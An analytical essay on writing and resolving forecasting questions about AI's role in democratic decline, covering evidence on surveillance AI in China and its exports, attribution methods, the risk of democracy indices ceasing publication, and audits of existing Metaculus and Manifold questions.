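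A one-standard-deviation larger stock of AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The reduction was at least half when AI and high-resolution cameras were bought together. Cameras without AI did not reduce the effect.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not significantly reduce the effect of the weather. This suggests that the result isn't explained by prefectures that buy a lot of technology being better run and having fewer angry residents. Past unrest and police hiring didn't explain it either.

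The estimate is imprecise, though, as the published standard errors imply a 95 per cent interval from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. They also suggest that the difference between police AI and other public AI could be due to chance, at least if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Unlike the weather, the amount of AI that a police force owned was not random. This is good evidence that facial recognition helps to suppress protest, but it comes from one country and one technology.

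The result is also hard to connect to a democracy score, because China's LDI is already close to zero. An MIT economist quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) says that autocracies with better surveillance "may end up looking less violent" because they can deter unrest before it starts.

Even with this evidence, the answer would depend on which clause the question uses. Beraja and colleagues found that local police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI. AI therefore seems to have replaced some officers, and without it the police might have kept order by hiring more. A question about AI and control in China would clearly meet the instrument clause but could still fail a test for necessary cause. The researchers don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

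### Surveillance AI in other countries

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the same four economists, covers 1,636 surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import the technology from China in years of domestic unrest. They were not more likely to do so before the unrest, and there was no similar pattern for other advanced technologies.

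These imports coincided with worse electoral institutions, measured by factors such as whether the opposition could run and whether the media were biased. Mature democracies that imported the same technology showed no such decline.

In a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024), the researchers regard the imports and the erosion as "the joint outcome of a regime's pursuit of greater political control", and they reject the reading that this is proof that surveillance AI damages weak democracies. A government that wants more control buys cameras and also harasses the opposition, and it might have harassed the opposition just as much without the cameras.

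They report suggestive evidence that autocracies and weak democracies with large imports during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies than similar countries with small imports. That is closer to entrenchment than anything V-Dem measures, but a government's wish for control could explain both the imports and the failure to democratize.

The trade data also show that an instrument clause is weak if it requires only that a country has bought surveillance AI. Among the 100 largest economies, 92 imported it at least once in those years. Some of the deals were between companies, but almost every country would still meet such a clause, so the clause has to require a political use.

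Comparable estimates for elections and public administration are hard to find. Recent work more often describes AI's possible effects than measures them. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, for example, argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching a whole population. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common assumption that AI favours autocracies over open societies. A resolver in 2029 will probably have no accepted effect size to apply to a country.

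### Comparison countries

Forecasters can estimate what would have happened without AI by looking at similar countries that used less of it. Suppose that a country adopts police facial recognition and its LDI falls by 0.12, while four similar countries without the technology fall by 0.05 on average, leaving a gap of 0.07 unexplained. If changes in LDI among such countries vary around a common trend with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.056, and a country would fall at least 0.07 further than the average of the other four by chance about one time in ten.

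Few countries have no surveillance AI, so the writer will usually have to compare heavy users with light ones. Comparing regions within one country, as in the Chinese study, is better because the regions share a national government. But V-Dem doesn't publish an LDI for regions, so the writer would have to measure another outcome, such as arrests or protests. For a single country, a comparison shows how much further the score fell than expected, but it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that was different about that country.

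### Tracing documented uses

A resolver can also list the steps of a decline and check whether officials used AI for each one, whether they could have taken the step without it, and whether the AI came first. Nord and colleagues report that Slovakia's government took direct control of law enforcement in 2024, closed the special prosecutor's office, and effectively took over the judiciary and the public broadcasters. A government can do all of this with laws and appointments. Unless evidence turns up that AI was used in some other way, a necessary-cause clause should resolve no for Slovakia.

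The United States is a less clear case. A legislature can stop investigating a president without AI, but AI could in principle help censor the media, another area where V-Dem recorded a large drop for 2025. AI tools are also being developed for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, to identify people to deport, and Bernard (2026) mentions recent scrutiny of them in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*. But tools still in development in 2026 can hardly explain scores for 2025.

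Tracing is the only one of these methods that examines how a particular decline happened, so it's the best basis for a panel's decision. Its weakness is that governments publish laws and appointments but often hide surveillance. Finding no evidence that AI was involved is therefore a stronger reason to doubt its role in an open society than in a closed one.

### V-Dem's digital-society indicators

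The main V-Dem indices leave out the Digital Society Project's survey on the internet and social media, which V-Dem helps collect, but a forecasting question can use that survey directly. According to *Data for Politics*, the data cover online censorship, the spread of false news and polarization on social media.

The variable v2smgovdom may be the most useful here. Experts rate how often a government spreads false information to influence its own population, from "extremely often" to "never or almost never". The study *Disinformation and Regime Survival* uses ratings from 2000 to 2022, so forecasters can compare later years with a long record from before chatbots.

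Expert ratings of government disinformation can't show that AI was responsible, because a ministry can also spread lies with paid staff. They are better at casting doubt on a claim that AI propaganda lowered a country's LDI, which they do when experts see no more government disinformation than before. If both scores worsen, that is weaker evidence for the claim, since experts who are too pessimistic about a country may rate it too low on both.

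### Questions conditional on adoption

A conditional pair can ask about AI's role before anything happens. For example, how likely is the LDI to fall by at least 0.10 between 2027 and 2030 if the national police start using live facial recognition in 2027, and how likely is it if they don't? A forecaster might be tempted to put the two answers into the formula for the attributable fraction. This invented example shows why that can go badly wrong:

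| | Governments seeking more control | Other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all governments | 20% | 80% |
| Adopt facial recognition | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of decline, with or without it | 40% | 5% |

In this example, AI has no effect on whether a democracy declines, yet 19 per cent of the governments that adopt it later preside over a decline, compared with 7 per cent of those that don't. Perfectly calibrated forecasters would give those two probabilities, and the formula would wrongly attribute 61 per cent of the declines among adopters to AI. This is the joint outcome that the trade researchers describe.

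Question writers can remove part of the distortion by asking separately about countries with and without earlier signs of a power grab, such as a place on V-Dem's Watchlist. A condition that the government doesn't control is better still, such as whether a foreign supplier's own government bans exports of the system. A ruling by the country's highest court is less suitable, because a court that permits the system may already have lost its independence.

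A single pair of questions also can't show whether forecasters estimated the difference well, because the police will either adopt the system or not, and the platform annuls the question whose condition wasn't met. Checking the estimates takes pairs from many countries. A pair for one country shows only what forecasters expected beforehand, and it should not be used afterwards as evidence of what caused the outcome.

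### When to drop the clause

A causal clause is worth keeping if a body with access to the evidence, such as a commission of inquiry, has already agreed to publish a finding by a set date. It can also work when the harmful act and the AI use are the same thing, for example if an automated system wrongly removes thousands of voters from the register. In most other cases, especially a gradual decline in one country over a few years, it's better to drop the clause and ask about the decline and the AI use separately.

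A third question about both outcomes can recover what a conditional pair would have shown:

Question A resolves yes if v2x_libdem for the named country is at least 0.10 lower for 2029 than for 2026, with both values taken from the first release of V-Dem's Country-Year dataset that covers 2029. Question B resolves yes if a court judgment, an official audit, or a report by Reuters or the Associated Press, published by 30 June 2030, states as fact that a national government body used an AI system between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 to identify, track or censor people because of their political activity. Internet shutdowns and bans on platforms do not count. Question C resolves yes if both A and B do.

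Suppose forecasters give 15 per cent for A (a democratic decline), 40 per cent for B (political use of AI) and 12 per cent for C (both). They then expect a decline in 30 per cent of cases with political use of AI (12 / 40) and in 5 per cent of cases without it (3 / 60). If all the sources are published, every question resolves and every forecast receives a score. The title of C should say that both things happened, and leave out "because of AI".

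## Planning for a source that stops publishing

A question about a democracy score for 2029 can be resolved only if V-Dem is still publishing in 2030. Relying on that is fairly safe over a few years, but much less safe over fifteen. In 2025, Freedom House lost most of its funding within a few months.

### Who pays for the main sources

V-Dem runs largely on Swedish public money. The Swedish Research Council pays part of its costs, and the University of Gothenburg has contributed substantially from the start (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *Organization and Management*). Stelter (2026, *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow*) also lists the European Commission, the World Bank, the US National Science Foundation and George Soros's Open Society Foundation as funders. The main financial risk to V-Dem is a cut in Swedish budgets, since the research council also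 helps pay for the supercomputers that run the measurement model. V-Dem changed directors in February 2026 and released version 16 on schedule a month later.

Freedom House received $80 million from the US government in 2024, or 88 per cent of its funding, according to a Reuters report by Chen. On 20 January 2025, an executive order froze American foreign aid. Freedom House says that this ultimately ended more than 80 per cent of its programmes, and that it laid off a large part of its staff. Its publications fared very differently:

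- *Freedom in the World* takes no government money and survived. But Freedom House diverted general funds away from it and laid off people who had worked on it part-time, so it planned to shorten many country reports in the 2025 edition.
- *Nations in Transit*, a yearly study of Central and Eastern Europe and Eurasia since 1995, lost all its funding, and Freedom House halted it.
- *Freedom on the Net* lost a grant that covered half its annual budget.
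- The China Dissent Monitor, a database of protests, went offline for several months until private donors paid for a relaunch in June 2025.

A question that named *Nations in Transit* would have lost its source even though the publisher still exists. Writers should therefore check how the publication itself is funded, as well as the organization behind it.

The EIU is a business that publishes its democracy index for free and sells more detailed country analysis to clients. No government can end the index by cutting a grant, but the EIU's owner could stop publishing it if it no longer attracts enough customers.

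Epoch AI depends heavily on one foundation. Its *Funders* page lists about $50 million in donations with stated amounts, about 96 per cent of it from Coefficient Giving, including $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The latest grant makes a sudden closure unlikely in the near future. But no grant on the list is specifically for the chip datasets or the Epoch Capabilities Index, so Epoch could drop one of them and continue its other work. It also does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models it evaluates.

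The chip data could also become less reliable even if Epoch AI keeps publishing it, because the estimates on its *AI Chip Owners* page rely on company disclosures. If Nvidia stopped describing its largest customers, Epoch could still publish a figure for each owner, but based on less evidence.

### When the evidence disappears

The aid cuts also affected the material raters use. The Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025) reports that the United States terminated more than 1,600 democracy and human rights grants worth over $14 billion, including most of its funding for independent media. Human Rights Watch's *US Foreign Aid Cuts Harm Human Rights Globally* (2026) reports that the cuts made abuses harder to document in 16 countries. European governments have reduced their democracy aid too, according to Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026).

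Having different funders doesn't protect the indices against this, because their raters rely on much of the same evidence. A government could keep a better score than it deserves because nobody recorded what it did. The risk is probably greatest at Freedom House, where analysts normally need an event to justify changing a score.

### How Polity and Doing Business ended

Polity, which rates countries from −10 to +10, received US government funding from 1994 until 29 February 2020. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces the scores, says the funding ended after a government consultant built an algorithm to assign scores automatically. It says updates are "embargoed and/or delayed" until it finds new funding.

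Polity's public dataset stops in 2018, but the center that produces it still posts scores for the United States on its home page. They include +8 for 2021 and 0 from 20 January 2025, when the center stopped considering the country a democracy. If a question written in 2019 had asked whether Polity would rate the United States below +6 in 2025, a resolver who accepts the home page would answer yes, while one who requires the dataset could not resolve it.

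Other pages make it even harder to tell whether Polity has ended. The Center for Systemic Peace's page *The Polity Project* says a new version is in development. Our World in Data's *Democracy age* (2024), a series based on Polity, ends in 2020, but its metadata gives July 2026 as the date of the last update. A recent date on a republisher's website therefore doesn't prove that the original source is active.

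The World Bank ended *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries by how easy their rules make it to run a company, because of irregularities in the data. In June 2020, staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and the World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) made the problem public on 27 August. The Bank paused the next edition, then ended the series on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). For more than a year, forecasters could not know whether there would be another edition.

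According to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*, the law firm WilmerHale found irregularities in the Doing Business data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, and linked the changes to China's data to pressure within the Bank. These irregularities also affected questions that had already resolved, so resolution criteria should say whether a correction can change an answer after the question has closed.

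### Late, hidden or gone

| What happens | Example | What the resolver should do |
|---|---|---|
| The series ends | *Doing Business*, 2021 | Start the fallback steps |
| An edition is late | EIU index for 2025, published in April instead of February | Wait until the deadline in the criteria |
| Data sit behind a paywall | EIU's detailed scores for many countries | Accept the figure from a subscriber or from a news report that quotes it |
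| The scope narrows | Shorter country reports at Freedom House | Resolve as usual if the named figure still appears |
| A new index has another name and new methods | *Business Ready*, which replaced *Doing Business* in 2024 | Use it only if it passes a test in the criteria |

Data behind a paywall can appear to be missing. The Greek broadcaster Skai's *Δείκτης Δημοκρατίας 2025* noted that the EIU's public summary left out the detailed figures for Greece, which only subscribers could see.

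A successor can look more similar to the original source than it is. The first edition of *Business Ready* covered 50 economies, compared with 190 in *Doing Business*. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) could cause the same confusion, but it can't replace a score out of 100 because it is published quarterly and gives eight areas labels such as "Stable" and "Under Pressure".

Polity could count as either late with an update or discontinued, depending on which of its pages you read. Only a deadline in the question's resolution criteria settles a case like this.

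### The chance of losing a source by 2040

If a source has the same chance *h* of ending each year, the chance that it ends within *n* years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If a source has a 3 per cent chance of ending each year, it has a 35 per cent chance of ending in the 14 years from 2026 to 2040. With an annual chance of 1 per cent, the 14-year chance is 13 per cent, and with 5 per cent it's 51 per cent.

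The 3 per cent is an assumption, but past publication records allow a crude check. *Freedom in the World*, *Freedom on the Net*, *Nations in Transit*, the EIU's index, V-Dem, Polity and *Doing Business* have about 175 years of regular publication between them. Three of the seven have stopped, a rate of 1.7 per cent a year. With so few endings, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.4 and 5 per cent, and these seven series were hand-picked, not randomly sampled.

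Naming more sources helps a lot if they fail independently. If each has a 35 per cent chance of being lost by 2040, the chance of losing both of two sources is 12 per cent, and the chance of losing all of three is 4 per cent. But one event, such as a large donor's withdrawal, might end all of them. The table splits each source's yearly risk of 3 per cent into a part shared with the others and a part of its own.

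| Shared part of the 3% yearly risk | One source lost by 2040 | Both of two lost | All three lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 1 point | 35% | 18% | 14% |
| 2 points | 35% | 26% | 25% |
| All 3 points | 35% | 35% | 35% |

If the sources share one percentage point of the risk of stopping publication, adding a second source almost halves the risk of being left with none, but adding a third reduces it only slightly more. It's usually better to add one backup with a different kind of funder than several that depend on the same funder.

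V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU are a good combination for guarding against the loss of a source, because V-Dem relies mainly on Swedish public money, Freedom House on American donors and the EIU on paying customers. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) could be a fourth source, but it would be a poor backup for V-Dem because it takes many of its indicators from there.

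Independent sources are harder to find for AI, because a second non-profit that tracks compute or capabilities may well have the same main donor as Epoch. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, compared with $60 million from the next largest funder on its list.

### Writing the fallback clause

Suppose the question is whether the American LDI will fall by at least 0.10 between 2030 and 2035. V-Dem should publish the score for 2035 around March 2036.

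**Waiting period.** The deadline should allow for a much longer delay than any in recent years. Freedom House's and the EIU's 2026 editions were several weeks later than those of 2025, so nine months is ample. The criteria should also name a time zone. Dawn dated Freedom House's 2026 report to 18 March, while Radio Tavisupleba's *Freedom House* (2026) article reported it on 19 March. The waiting period can end early if the publisher announces that it won't produce the edition.

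If V-Dem published the figure and its website later disappeared, the original question can still be resolved from an archived copy. V-Dem (2026) allows anyone to copy and share its dataset, and Epoch AI's licence allows the same for its data. A historical data project within Demscore, the research service that V-Dem belongs to, ended in 2024, but its data remain available. However, an archive won't contain scores for a year that nobody rated.

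If V-Dem stops publishing, another university could legally build on its data, but it would have to recruit experts again because V-Dem keeps their identities secret. The resolution criteria should accept a successor only if it publishes the same variable for both years that the question compares.

A substitute index lets a question resolve after its original source stops publishing, but it can change the answer. The writer therefore has to fix the conversion before anyone knows which answer it favours. Pew Research Center's table of American scores allows a test of one conversion, which treats a 6-point fall in Freedom House's score as equivalent to a 0.10 fall in the LDI. Of the 16 five-year periods ending in 2010 to 2025, the LDI fell by at least 0.10 in four and Freedom House's score fell by at least 6 points in five. The two rules give the same answer in 13 periods, but they disagree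 about the most dramatic one, from 2020 to 2025, when the LDI fell by 0.16 and Freedom House's score by only 2 points.

Three people are enough for a panel if they answer a narrow question. If the question resolves at a distant date, the criteria should include the platform's method for choosing the panelists, because anyone named in 2026 may be unavailable ten years later.

**Annulment.** This comes last, with its own deadline, so that the question can't stay open indefinitely.

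The whole clause could read:

> The question resolves yes if v2x_libdem for the United States is at least 0.10 lower for 2035 than for 2030, with both values taken from the first release of V-Dem's Country-Year dataset that covers 2035. If V-Dem published that release but it is no longer online, the resolver uses an archived copy, unless V-Dem withdrew the data because of errors. If V-Dem withdrew the data for that reason, has not published the release by 31 December 2036 (UTC), or announces earlier that it will not, the resolver uses the first of the following rules that applies. (1) If V-Dem has named a successor that publishes v2x_libdem for both years by that date, the resolver uses the successor's values. (2) If Freedom House has published *Freedom in the World 2036* by that date, the question resolves yes if the total score for the United States is at least 6 points lower than in *Freedom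 in the World 2031*, and otherwise no. (3) The platform appoints three political scientists from different institutions who have published on American democracy and have not forecast on this question, and they decide by majority vote whether v2x_libdem would more likely than not have been at least 0.10 lower. (4) If the panel has not decided by 30 June 2037, the platform annuls the question.

If V-Dem has a 3 per cent chance of ending each year, it has a 26 per cent chance of ending before March 2036. If one percentage point of that annual risk comes from events that would also end *Freedom in the World*, there is about a 13 per cent chance that both will end by then and the panel will be needed. Annulment would be much less likely.

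### When annulment distorts the record

Annulling a question, so that nobody gains or loses points, is neutral if sources stop publishing equally often in good and bad outcomes. If they stop more often in bad outcomes, the questions that remain make the world look safer than it was.

Suppose 100 questions each ask about democratic decline in a different country, and decline happens in 20. The source fails for 40 per cent of the countries that decline and 5 per cent of the others. That leaves 12 questions that resolve yes and 76 that resolve no, so the record shows declines in 14 per cent of cases instead of 20. A forecaster who gave every country the correct 20 per cent would look too pessimistic. In general, if *p* is the true chance of decline, *a* is the chance that the source fails after a decline and *b* is the chance that it fails otherwise, the recorded rate is

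p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b))

| Source fails after a decline | Source fails otherwise | True rate of decline | Rate in the scored questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 17% |
| 40% | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| 80% | 5% | 20% | 5% |

Forecasters who understand this have a reason to answer 14 per cent, because they receive a score only if the source survives. A policymaker who reads their forecast as the chance of decline will underestimate the danger.

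Such a link can arise when a government controls funding for a source that rates it. The US administration that cut off most of Freedom House's income in 2025 was also in office when the country's score fell by 3 points. Freedom House survived, but a question about a government's conduct should preferably use a source whose funding that government doesn't control. For the United States, V-Dem meets that condition better than an organization that relies on American grants, but it would be less suitable for a question about Sweden, where it is based.

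With AI data, the distortion could go the other way. Epoch keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so a crash in those stocks would hurt its finances just as AI companies were losing economic power. If Epoch stopped publishing as a result, the annulled questions would tend to be ones in which power had become less concentrated.

Asking a separate question about whether V-Dem will publish scores for 2035 by the end of 2036 is better than counting a missing source as a yes, which would let an ordinary budget cut resolve a question about dictatorship. If forecasters expect publication to be much less likely after a decline, readers can adjust their estimates of decline to account for this. The platform can also record why it annulled each question and publish a panel's best guess at the answer, so that anyone who later calculates how often countries declined can include the missing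 cases.

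## Auditing existing forecasting questions and rewriting one

Metaculus and Manifold already host questions that depend on EIU and V-Dem scores for the United States. Some have passed their deadlines, so we can check which parts of their wording mattered.

### Questions on the EIU score

Four Manifold questions use the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, but their resolution criteria are very different, and none mentions AI. *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States* is about a drop to a lower category, and *In what years will the EIU rate the U.S* is about a return to the top one. *USA's 2025 Economist Democracy Index score?* and *Will the U.S. be more democratic in 2024* are about the score itself.

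| Question | Trigger | If the EIU doesn't publish |
|---|---|---|
| No longer a democracy before 2030 | "Hybrid regime" or "authoritarian regime" in any report published before 1 January 2030 | No rule |
| Full democracy, year by year | The category for that year | Annul that year |
| Score for 2025 | The exact score | Annul after 30 June 2026 |
| More democratic in 2024 than in 2022 | A score above 7.85 | Annul after 2025, unless the EIU still plans to publish |

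The last two questions are due to be resolved. The answer to the comparison is no, because the United States scored 7.85 for both 2022 and 2024 and the question's author had specified that 7.85 or less means no. The answer to the other question is 7.65, the score for 2025. That score came out on 7 April 2026, although the question's author expected it in the first quarter. A deadline of 31 March would have annulled the question a week before the score came out, but the deadline was 30 June.

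The last row's exception for late reports is risky. Polity's publisher has described its updates as delayed for years, and a question with this exception could stay open just as long.

The first question has no rule for a missing report. It resolves no if the United States counts as a democracy in all reports through 2029, so if the EIU discontinued the index in 2027, the question would resolve as if the country had kept its rating.

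Traders put the chance of a yes at 18 per cent in October 2025. The index for 2029 will appear in 2030, so only the editions for 2026, 2027 and 2028 can still trigger a yes. The score would have to fall by 1.65 points over those three editions, or 0.55 a year. That is almost three times the fall in 2025, so the forecast was probably too high.

*Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026), a forum essay, argues by contrast that markets react too little to democratic decline because traders gain little from tying up money for years. It reports that a similar Metaculus question fell from 25 to 17 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026. But it also cites a study by Page and Clemen of 1,787 real-money markets, which found that unlikely events far in the future were overpriced. This suggests that markets overestimate the chance of such events.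 A commenter adds that Metaculus forecasters don't put up any money.

The essay also compares different periods. It contrasts the small market changes with a 14-point fall in the ratings given by Bright Line Watch's experts, but that fall happened between November 2024 and April 2025. The experts' average rating rose from 54 in September 2025 to 57 in February–March 2026.

Dates also cause problems on Metaculus. In November 2025, 94 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the Economist Democracy Index for the United States* (2025) expected a score of 7.37 for 2026. The question is scheduled to resolve on 1 March 2027, but the EIU published its last edition in April. Metaculus' *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?* (2020) should resolve on 1 August 2040, when the newest index will cover 2039. A resolver will have to decide whether to use that edition or wait for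 the one that covers 2040.

Two of the long-range forecasts also contradict each other. In February 2025, the 2040 question had a median of 7.2 and a lower quartile of 6.44. Interpolating linearly between them gives about a 43 per cent chance of a score below 7 in 2040. A month earlier, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index* gave only a 30 per cent chance of a drop below 7 at any time by 2040. A drop at any time by 2040 should be at least as likely as a score below 7 in 2040, unless "by 2040" excludes 2040 itself. The two questions had only 54 and 33 forecasters, so neither figure deserves much weight.

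PredictMarketCap, a site that tracks prediction markets, shows different thresholds in the title and rule of a question on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events. Its page *Will the US fall below 7.80 during the Trump Administration* gives 7.75 as the threshold in the rule. A score of 7.77 would have met the title's threshold but not the rule's. The market has several thresholds, so the tracker may have mixed them up. The 2025 score is below both 7.75 and 7.80. Kalshi's end date of 17 May 2029 is better than Metaculus' dates because it leaves time for a late edition of the index covering 2028.

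### Questions on V-Dem's categories

A Manifold question on V-Dem asks whether the United States will "still be a liberal democracy" at the end of Donald Trump's term. According to the forum essay, the question's probability fell from 69 per cent in October 2025 to 40 per cent on 5 March 2026. One 18-point drop followed a suggestion to change the criteria. On 17 March, V-Dem released the report that reclassified the country (Verfassungsblog, *Losing Liberal Democracy*, 2026). By June the probability had fallen to 10 per cent (Accrue, *Manifold Creator*).

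"The end of his term" can refer to several datasets. When the term ends on 20 January 2029, the newest release will be version 18, which describes 2027. Version 19 should follow in March 2029 and describe 2028, his last full year in office. Version 19 is the better choice, but the question writer has to specify it. The choice could affect how the question resolves, because the American liberal component for 2025 was only 0.05 below the threshold for a liberal democracy.

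Metaculus' *Will the US continuously be a Liberal Democracy* is stricter. In January 2025, forecasters gave probabilities of 82 per cent for 2030, 73 per cent for 2040 and 60 per cent for 2050. If V-Dem's categories decide the answer, the reclassification of the US for 2025 resolves all three forecasts to No, and a recovery in 2028 would make no difference. Only a revision of the 2025 score could reverse the answer, so such a question also needs to specify a fixed version of the dataset.

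### Questions that rely on judgement

Manifold's question *Will Trump 2.0 be the end of Democracy as we know it?* stood at 25 per cent in February 2026. Its examples of such an end include martial law and ignoring a material order from the Supreme Court. But it resolves yes only if people consider the event a fundamental ending of democracy and "multiple major news organizations declare as much". News organizations rarely make such declarations, so several of the listed events could happen without the question resolving yes.

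Manifold's *Will the U.S. slide into the tenets of fascism* resolved yes on four parts and no on two. The creator answered yes to "Authoritarian Leadership", which required Trump to "significantly undermine" checks and balances, and no to "Rejection of Pluralism and Democracy". Someone with a stricter idea of "significantly" could have answered no to the first as well.

The two Manifold questions on AI from the opening section are also hard to resolve. The question about a discontinuous increase in the concentration of power has no numerical threshold. A writer could fix it by choosing one data series, such as Epoch AI's ownership data, and removing the causal claim from the title.

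The criteria for the question about "AI-caused administrative disempowerment" before 2030 must specify whether AI has to be a necessary cause or whether its use as an instrument is enough.

### Counting events instead

A question writer can avoid indices by asking about events. Manifold's *Will the US exhibit strong signs of autocracy if Trump wins* lists criteria, at least six of which must be met by 20 January 2029. One requires the administration to defy at least three federal court orders and say openly that it won't comply. Requiring an open statement makes the criterion easy to check but excludes quiet defiance.

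The largest project of this kind is the US Democracy Threat Index, which Metaculus runs with Bright Line Watch. According to Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), Bright Line Watch selected 39 indicators in six areas: electoral integrity, political rights, civil liberties, the rule of law, checks and balances, and the integrity of information. Each indicator is a question about whether an observable event will happen within a two-year period, and forecasters answer it for both 2025–2026 and 2027–2028. The index also includes answers for 2021–2024, added in hindsight to provide base rates.

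The index is the average probability across all the questions, so a higher value means a greater threat. The forecast for 2027–2028 peaked at 47 per cent in late 2025 and later settled at 39 per cent, according to Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten. He thinks the November special elections or a grand jury's refusal to indict one of Trump's opponents may explain the decline.

By August 2026, 11 of the 37 remaining questions for 2025–2026 had resolved yes, according to Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). Four of those 11 events happened before the launch on 11 December 2025. A resolved yes counts as 100 per cent, so the index for this period can't end below about 30.

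Equal weights can give minor events a lot of influence. One question, about senior military leaders joining election campaigns, resolved yes because Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, filed to run for the House of Representatives less than six months after leaving active duty. Forecasters had given it a 7 per cent chance, so its resolution raised the average by about 2.5 points (93 / 37). If the chance that the president suspends habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, rose from 5 to 50 per cent, the average would rise by only 1.2 points.

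The index also counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. Bright Line Watch asked experts what would happen if the Department of Justice announced an investigation or prosecution of a high-profile opposition figure in 2027 or 2028. On average, they gave a 79 per cent chance that charges would follow in the first such case, but only a 7 per cent chance of a conviction by the end of 2030. The index can therefore be high while the courts still work, and it doesn't measure entrenchment.

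### Disputes about events

Even when a question depends on a specific event, somebody has to notice the event and decide whether it counts. Lacore's candidacy met the criteria in January 2026, yet the Metaculus forecast was still at 7 per cent when the question resolved. Two AI forecasting systems, Preseen and FutureSearch, had found the case and answered 100 and 99 per cent. On a question about government benefits for companies that had paid groups linked to the president, the two systems put the probability at 97 and 92 per cent, while the Metaculus forecast was 13 per cent. FutureSearch cited a contract worth over $100 million for GEO Group, which had donated $1 million to a pro-Trump political committee. Metaculus then resolved the question yes.

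Metaculus annulled a question about merger approvals because the criteria misstated the roles of two agencies and required information that isn't public. It also mistakenly resolved a question about military deployments as "yes", then annulled it and relaunched it in July.

Some disagreements are still open. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a state law against lawsuits meant to silence critics would be repealed at 3 per cent, while Preseen put it at 98 per cent. Bright Line Watch did not consider the AI systems' evidence sufficient for a yes. On a question about delayed economic statistics, forecasters differed on whether a delay caused by a government shutdown counts.

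Some of the disagreement seems to be about wording, since forecasters seem to agree more about what will happen than about whether past events meet the criteria. The correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecasts was 0.30 for 2025–2026, when some possible evidence already existed, and 0.88 for 2027–2028. Part of the difference arises because the later set includes events that had already happened once and that everyone expects again, but without those the correlation was still 0.65. Before publishing a question, a writer can check whether its criteria are ambiguous by asking a few people to apply them to cases from the past two years.

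### Who chooses the events

Scott Alexander likes the index's transparency but worries about who selects the questions. He cites, for example, the questions about companies that receive favours after spending money on a group or cryptocurrency linked to the president. He considers such coins a uniquely Republican form of corruption so far, so leaving them out would have biased the index towards finding corruption among Democrats. But he can't rule out that the selectors searched harder for Republican methods than for Democratic ones.

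The same problem affects the figures for 2021–2024. Bright Line Watch chose the events in 2025, when that year's worries were fresh and earlier events might have seemed dull. A lower count for the earlier years may reflect this choice as much as a healthier democracy.

A commenter on Metaculus' announcement makes the sharper accusation that left-wing academics listed things they expected from the current administration. The commenter also disputes a past answer in the index, that the Department of Justice did not override normal procedures to protect Joe Biden's family, despite the plea deal it offered his son. Metaculus replied that Bright Line Watch has criticized Biden too, and that its experts' ratings were fairly stable in Trump's first term. This is some evidence that the group rates governments fairly, but it could still have chosen a one-sided list of events.

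Alexander expects the bias to fade if the list stays fixed, since nobody in 2025 could tailor it to the scandals of 2035. He also wants a published policy for adding questions. Another safeguard would be to have people from each party nominate half of the events, and to publish a separate average for each half.

None of the index questions quoted in Bright Line Watch's July report requires AI to have played a part. The index can provide evidence of democratic erosion, but a separate question has to cover AI's role in it.

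### Rewriting the weak draft

The weak draft from the opening section was "Will AI lead to a less democratic United States by 2035?" These five questions replace it:

> A. *Decline.* Resolves yes if v2x_libdem for the United States is at least 0.10 lower for 2035 than for 2026.
>
> B. *Executive power.* Resolves yes if the average of v2x_jucon and v2xlg_legcon, V-Dem's indices of judicial and legislative constraints on the executive, is at least 0.10 lower for the United States for 2035 than for 2026.
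>
> C. *Persistence.* Resolves yes if v2x_libdem for the United States is at least 0.10 lower for both 2035 and 2037 than for 2026.
>
> D. *Political use of AI.* Resolves yes if, by 31 December 2036, a federal court, an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office finds, or Reuters or the Associated Press reports as fact, that a federal body used an AI system between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035 to identify, track or censor at least 1,000 US citizens because of their political activity. An AI system is software that uses a model trained on data to classify people, images or text, or to generate content. Facial recognition and ranking algorithms count.
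>
> E. *Both.* Resolves yes if A and D both resolve yes, and no if either resolves no.
>
> *Data.* The resolver uses unrounded values from V-Dem's Country-Year dataset. All values for A and B come from the first release that covers 2035, and all values for C from the first that covers 2037. If V-Dem has not published the required release by 31 December 2036 (for A and B) or 31 December 2038 (for C), the platform appoints three political scientists who have not forecast on these questions. They decide by majority vote whether the scores would more likely than not have met the threshold. If they have not decided within six months, the platform annuls the question. If D resolves yes but the platform has annulled A, it also annuls E.

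The baseline year affects what forecasters are predicting. After the steep fall in 2025, a 2024 baseline would make question A mostly about whether the country recovers, while a 2026 baseline makes it about further decline.

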